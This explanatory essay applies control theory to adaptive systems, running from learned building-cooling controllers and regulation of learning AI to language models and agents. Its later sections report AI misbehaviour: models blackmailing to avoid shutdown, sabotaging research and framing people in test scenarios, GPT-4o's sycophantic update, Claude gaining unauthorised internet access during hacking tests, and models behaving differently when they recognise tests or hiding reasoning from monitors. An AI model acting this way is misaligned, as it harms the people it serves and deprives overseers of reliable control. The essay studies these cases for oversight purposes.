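*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives stronger evidence from two other sites, a university and a building with shops and apartments. The researchers ran the learned controller and a conventional one on alternate days for three months, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. Under the learned controller, the cooling systems used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, with similar comfort.

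The learned controller chose set points, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and ordinary feedback controllers tracked them. It therefore did part of the job that Sheridan gave to a human supervisor. It retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so the networks that made the decisions changed throughout the trial.

Several networks, trained slightly differently, predicted the results of each action. The controller used their average μ and their disagreement σ. It kept an action only if

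μ + ασ ≤ the limit

where the designer chooses α. Suppose the water must stay below 8 degrees and α is 1. An action with a prediction of 7.2 and a disagreement of 0.3 passes, while one with 7.6 and 0.6 does not. Among the actions that passed, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest μ + ασ for energy. Occasionally it favoured low values of μ − ασ instead, which made uncertain actions more attractive and so produced informative data.

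Luo and colleagues needed those data because the conventional controller had left many settings unchanged. Networks trained on its records predicted energy use well, but their predictions hardly depended on the actions, which is the old problem of too little excitation. As part of the remedy, the team trained only on data from the learned controller, although there was about ten times as much from the conventional one. The team also wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge, such as how energy use should change when a chiller switches off, and relied mainly on the results to decide whether to deploy a new model.

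People also had to keep revising the limits. The controller worked under 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Building managers could easily recognise a violation but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action, so engineers had to work out with the managers which ones were necessary.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two trials as reinforcement learning but not the data-centre system, because no public primary source rules out that it was predictive control. Luo and colleagues, though, call their algorithm similar to the data-centre one. Both "reinforcement learning" and "predictive control" fit a program that predicts the results of actions and picks the best. It matters more to the operators that the program's predictions change as it learns.

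### Where regulators draw the line

Google could decide for itself how much to let its cooling system change, but makers of aircraft, medical devices and other regulated products need rules on how much a system may change in service.

| Rules | What the machine may change alone | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation roadmap, for systems that finish learning before approval | Its outputs, but not the learned model | Every new version of the model |
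| US medical devices with a predetermined change control plan | Whatever the plan allows, once the new version passes the plan's tests | The plan, and significant changes outside it |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Changes that the developer fixed in advance at the first assessment | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or the system's purpose |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach in 2024 in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which is a plan for developing safety methods, not a regulation. The roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which "can continue learning during operation" (FAA slides, 2024). The main concern, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, is that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original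 safety profile".

An operator can still collect data from a learned system in service. According to *Static vs. Dynamic*, an article by flyingforaliving, the developer uses the data to train a new version, which goes through safety assurance before it flies. This can take weeks or months. The article takes the roadmap to mean that the FAA is not ready to certify systems that learn in service.

The distinction depends on whether the model changes. A network like the one in *RAPTOR* would presumably count as learned AI, because its weights are fixed even though it flies each aircraft differently. That seems reasonable, since engineers can test the same network over many conditions before approval. Those tests would have to include sequences of events, because the network's next action depends on its recent inputs. An adaptive layer is harder to classify, because the learned network stays fixed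 while a few gains below it change in flight.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The agency has also drafted guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still described this guidance as proposed in a paper prepared for a September 2026 conference.

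### Approving a procedure instead of a version

A quadrotor that retrains every five seconds produces 720 versions of its policy an hour, too many for anyone to approve one by one. A regulator can instead approve the procedure that produces them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024.

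In a plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance covers both manual and automatic software changes, so a plan can in principle let a device update itself.

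The plan for a program that finds fractures in adults' X-rays might allow retraining on images from new hospitals if the new version still detects at least 90 per cent of fractures in a separate test. The plan would not cover using the program to diagnose a different disease. The 90 per cent limit works somewhat like projection in an adaptation law, except that it applies to measured performance instead of the parameters.

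If the test contains 100 fractures, a version whose true detection rate is only 87 per cent will pass nearly one time in four. If the manufacturer tries five such versions, each on a fresh test of this size, the chance that at least one passes is almost three in four. With 1,000 fractures in the test, a single such version would pass less than one time in 300. A plan that allows frequent updates therefore needs large tests, and has to limit or account for repeated attempts.

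The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and the safety of regulated products. Developers must have such a system assessed before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For many uses the developer does this assessment itself, so its own employees may approve the changes it wants to make.

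Article 15 of the Act uses "feedback loops" in a narrower sense than control engineers do. If a system continues to learn, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. For example, a program that selects patients for a scan may later learn only from the patients it selected, with no data on those it wrongly turned away.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028, so developers need to check which dates are in force.

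Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which may be the hardest requirement to meet because neither training nor instructions prevented the bias in laboratory studies.

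## Adaptation and human supervision of language models and agents, 2022 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. Companies keep retraining the models behind products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Some of the training data consists of people's opinions of the model's answers, whereas the learned controllers that retrained every day in commercial buildings used readings such as temperature and energy use. A language model becomes an agent when software lets it run programs, send email or browse websites, and returns the results to it.

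A coding agent fits the control engineer's diagram fairly well. In the inner feedback loop, it edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. Training is a slower loop that changes the model, and people supervise both loops.

| Control term | In the motor example | In a language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The wanted speed | The user's request |
| Controller | u = k(r − y) | The model |
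| Plant | The motor | The user, and any files, programs and websites the model can affect |
| Adaptation law | The equation that changes k | Training that changes the model's weights to increase a reward |
| Reference model | 3/(s + 3) | A written description of good behaviour, plus people's judgement |
| Supervisor | A technician | People who test, approve, withdraw or stop the model |

The weights of such a model normally stay fixed between updates. The model can still adjust to a user during a conversation, because its input includes the conversation so far. The fixed quadrotor network adjusted to each aircraft in much the same way. An update is closer to tuning on request than to continuous adaptation, since people start it, test the result and then keep the weights fixed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

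The control analogy is least exact for the user. In the motor example, the person who sets the speed is not part of the motor, and the sensor is a separate device. A chatbot's user sets the command, is part of the plant, and acts as a sensor when rating the answers. The model's answers can therefore affect the person who rates them.

### A safety filter for an agent

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) apply control theory to the interaction between people and an AI system, which they model as a game that develops over time. They propose a safety filter that would monitor the AI while it runs and change its intended actions as little as possible, like the barrier filters on cars. They offer this as a challenge for control engineers and AI researchers to work on together.

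Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices from an account that holds $1,400 and must never fall below $1,000, so the margin h is $400. If the filter limits each payment to a quarter of the current margin, the agent can pay up to $100 now and less next time. The balance then stays at or above $1,000, whatever the model outputs.

If the agent proposes to pay a $250 invoice and the limit is $100, the nearest permitted action is to pay $100, which may be no use to anyone. A car that accelerates slightly less than its driver wanted still does roughly the right thing, but making only part of a payment or a program change can be worse than doing nothing. The filter would need to choose between whole actions, such as paying the full invoice or asking a person.

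Conversations are harder still, because nobody has an equation for h that measures how close a conversation is to harming someone, as distance measures how close a vehicle is to a wall. The obvious backup action, refusing to answer, can also do harm if the user needs urgent help. These filters seem most promising for agents whose limits people can state as amounts of money or access rights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

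OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that rate their answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules (the Model Spec), and whether users like them.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

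An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 in users' ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 in users' ratings. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which works like the leak towards a good initial guess in sigma modification. If β is the strength of the penalty and training finds the best trade-off, then

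odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp((R_flattering − R_frank)/β)

where R is the total reward for each answer. Suppose the starting model flatters 20 per cent of the time and β is 0.02.

| Weight on the primary signal | Reward for frankness | Reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 65% |

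If two changes each lower the weight by 0.1, an engineer who tests either one alone will find 8 per cent flattery, still below the starting model's 20 per cent. With both changes, the model flatters most of the time. A penalty ten times stronger would limit flattery with both changes to 23 per cent, but it would also limit useful training. With the weight at 0.8, training would reduce flattery only to 14 per cent, instead of 0.5 per cent.

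Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on standard sets of questions about skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality, with generally good results. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test before release measured sycophancy, the company's term for excessive eagerness to please, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

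The company also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, in what it called "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results from users, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained about the model, which flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, which it supplied. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If one in 10,000 of them received a harmful answer, that would be 50,000 people.

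OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. This took effect quickly because it did not alter the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's return to the old version resembled a Simplex switch to a trusted older program, except that it came only after all users had received the update. It could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

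OpenAI then decided that behaviour problems could block a release even if the only evidence was an imperfect measurement or a tester's impression. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned trials with volunteers. The testers who had felt that something was wrong gained more influence over the decision. This seems at least as important as the new tests, because the next problem may again be one that no test measures.

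### Parameter drift and misleading sensors

The GPT-4o case partly resembles parameter drift. In the drift runs, the motor's output looked steadily better while the feedback gain rose towards instability. In OpenAI's trials, users rated the model well, but it had become worse in a way that did not show in their ratings. Both cases show the risk of judging an adaptive system only by the quantity it adapts to.

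However, drift and GPT-4o's flattery have different causes. Drift builds up under a fixed adaptation law, often because a constant command provides too little information. GPT-4o had plenty of varied data and changed in one step after people altered the reward. Drift also ends in an oscillation that the ordinary speed sensor detects, whereas more thumbs-up ratings for flattering answers would only have made flattery appear more desirable.

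A sensor that the controller can influence is a closer match. Suppose the motor voltage u also disturbs the speed sensor, so that the sensor reads y + 0.5u when the true speed is y. At a steady speed y equals 2u, so the reading is 2.5u. If the command is 1 and a controller adjusts the voltage until the reading is 1, the voltage settles at 0.4 and the true speed at 0.8. The speed error of 0.2 does not appear in the reading, and varying the commands would only help an algorithm learn more accurately how the reading, rather than the true speed, depends on the voltage.

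The remedy in the motor is a second sensor that the voltage does not affect. OpenAI's expert testers and the users who wrote complaints served the same purpose. A later measurement might also do so, because a rating given a second after an answer can't show whether the advice was good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

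### A written standard instead of a reference model

The motor's adaptation law could calculate an error because the reference model gave a definite speed at every moment. Nobody has a comparable simulated assistant that gives the right answer to every request. OpenAI describes the behavior it wants in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does so in a document it calls a constitution. Both are written in prose, so someone has to decide how they apply to a particular answer. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, but the company had no corresponding measurement.

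The goal itself can also be uncertain. Someone who shares a poem may want encouragement or criticism, may not know which, and may be grateful for the criticism only months later. OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit everyone. ChatGPT also changed how people used it, and the company's goals for it changed in response. OpenAI found that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and it decided to give such use more weight in its safety work.

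Someone has to decide on the goal before an adaptation law can work. Sheridan and Hennessy expected supervisors to set subgoals, but the supervisor of a language model also has to revise the main goal during training.

### Training that carries over to new situations

If nobody can write down the right answer to every request, it matters a great deal whether training in some situations improves behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. In one, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is also having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail.

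When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness training used ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training did not adequately cover agents with tools, which fell back on patterns from their pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In control terms, the training signal contained too few examples of the conditions in which the agent would operate. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

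They then compared sets of training examples. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the pieces of words a model reads and writes.

| Further training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI resists temptation | 30 | 15% |
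| Similar scenarios, with fuller reasoning about ethics | About 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 | About 1% |

Examples that showed only the right action had little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples worked much better when the answers also explained why the action was right. To produce the advice in the last row, Claude wrote a first answer and then revised it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, so the written standard seems to have been useful once there was a way to apply it to each example.

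Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing examples with a preference model, a network that scores answers during training. This worked even worse than the plain examples in the second row. They think the preference model of the time, like Claude itself, was poor at judging proper behaviour in these scenarios, and an adaptive loop cannot correct a fault that its measuring instrument shares.

Training on scenarios like the tests also reduced misbehaviour in the tests without reducing it in separate audits. An engineer who relied on the tests would have lost a way of detecting the fault while most of it remained, much as a constant command can leave the motor with no error but the wrong parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a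 model trained with the broader methods.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because each round could undo the effects of the one before. But that round used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it was an easier test than a round that rewards a model only for completing tasks.

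If a model passed 1,000 runs of such tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million similar situations would produce 3,000 failures. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0 per cent does not guarantee the same result outside the tests.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, has been less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues found their best methods by comparing many, and the most obvious one reduced misbehaviour only from 22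 to 15 per cent.

### Models that design the training

The search for better training methods is a loop above the adaptive loop, and models have begun to run it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned this work to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains a model for about half an hour, checks its scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of scored test questions) and tries again.

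The agents worked on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark they had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods outperformed theirs. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help. Researchers given months might have done better.

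Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can already measure. They argue that this makes the work comparatively safe to automate, because researchers can use a score, rather than fallible judgement, to tell whether a method works. However, OpenAI's scores for the GPT-4o update were also good, even though the update was faulty. Testing on a separate benchmark gives some protection, but only against faults that somebody has thought to measure.

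Models already do a good deal of the work at Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, one of which is that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business. Claude's role means that the controller increasingly helps design its own successor, which no adaptation law in the motor example could do.

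### More activity than people can read

Coding agents have made many people supervisors. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic examined, among other things, whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. Some of these supervisors never had the skills that Bainbridge worried supervisors would lose.

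A user can have the agent ask permission before certain steps. Suppose it asks once a minute, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Someone who worked with it for 20 hours a week would get 1,200 requests a week and a dangerous one about every eight weeks, so approving requests without reading them would nearly always turn out well.

Records of approvals would not reveal this, because careful and habitual approvals are both recorded as the same click. Interruptions are more informative, since the user must have noticed something, but a low rate could mean either a good agent or an inattentive person. To distinguish these, an employer could insert a few requests that ought to be refused and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic's sample also averages fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to show how one person's attention changes over months.

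Companies that supervise their own models have a larger version of the problem. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 records of the models' work and reported three such incidents in July.

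The scan had missed a set of records, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. The records included a fourth incident, from January. Nobody had known about it for about seven months, and it came to light partly because of the planned outside review.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work at a minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

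That result is reassuring, but it does not show how many incidents the search would miss. A search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41 per cent of the time. Using Claude to review Claude's work also carries a risk, because related models may have the same blind spots.

It was also hard to tell which part of the system had failed. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later withdrew from that position, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. In control terms, the plant differed from its description. A good controller should tolerate some difference, so a fault in the plant does not rule out a fault in the controller.

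### A controller with information about its supervisor

The motor's controller, u = k(r − y), contains no term for the technician who may turn k down. A controller can resist a supervisor it does not represent, as the autopilot of the Airbus at Nagoya did when it opposed its pilot's push. But a language model is trained on text about AI companies, their tests and their plans, which can make its behaviour depend on who seems to be watching.

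An engineer can count on a motor to respond the same way during a test and after it, but a language model that has read about a test may behave differently in it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore did most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the story called the AI Claude than when it used another name, which suggests that the effect of the training depended partly on the character.

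If a model behaves well because it treats a situation as a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The hacking incidents involved the opposite mistake, because Claude had been told that real systems were simulated.

Supervisors can try to check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey warns that this may become less useful because models are doing more of their reasoning inside the network, without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that examine the network's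 internal activity directly.

Such a monitor would be a new kind of sensor for the higher loop. Bainbridge asked for decisions that people can follow. Written reasoning has given the supervisors of language models something close to that, but they may lose it as the models improve.

### What outside reviewers could check

A company that trains, tests and sells a model has an incentive to judge it safe, so outside reviewers add a further loop. In October 2026, three reviewers from METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not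 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The motor was safe for a similar reason at a gain of 0.65, whether or not anyone knew about its hidden factor. This kind of safety lasts only until someone raises the gain. Raising the gain corresponds to making a model more capable, which AI companies are trying to do.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

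METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on the removed evidence, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

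METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. By early December, Lindsey was describing the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model than the Mythos 5 covered by the risk report.
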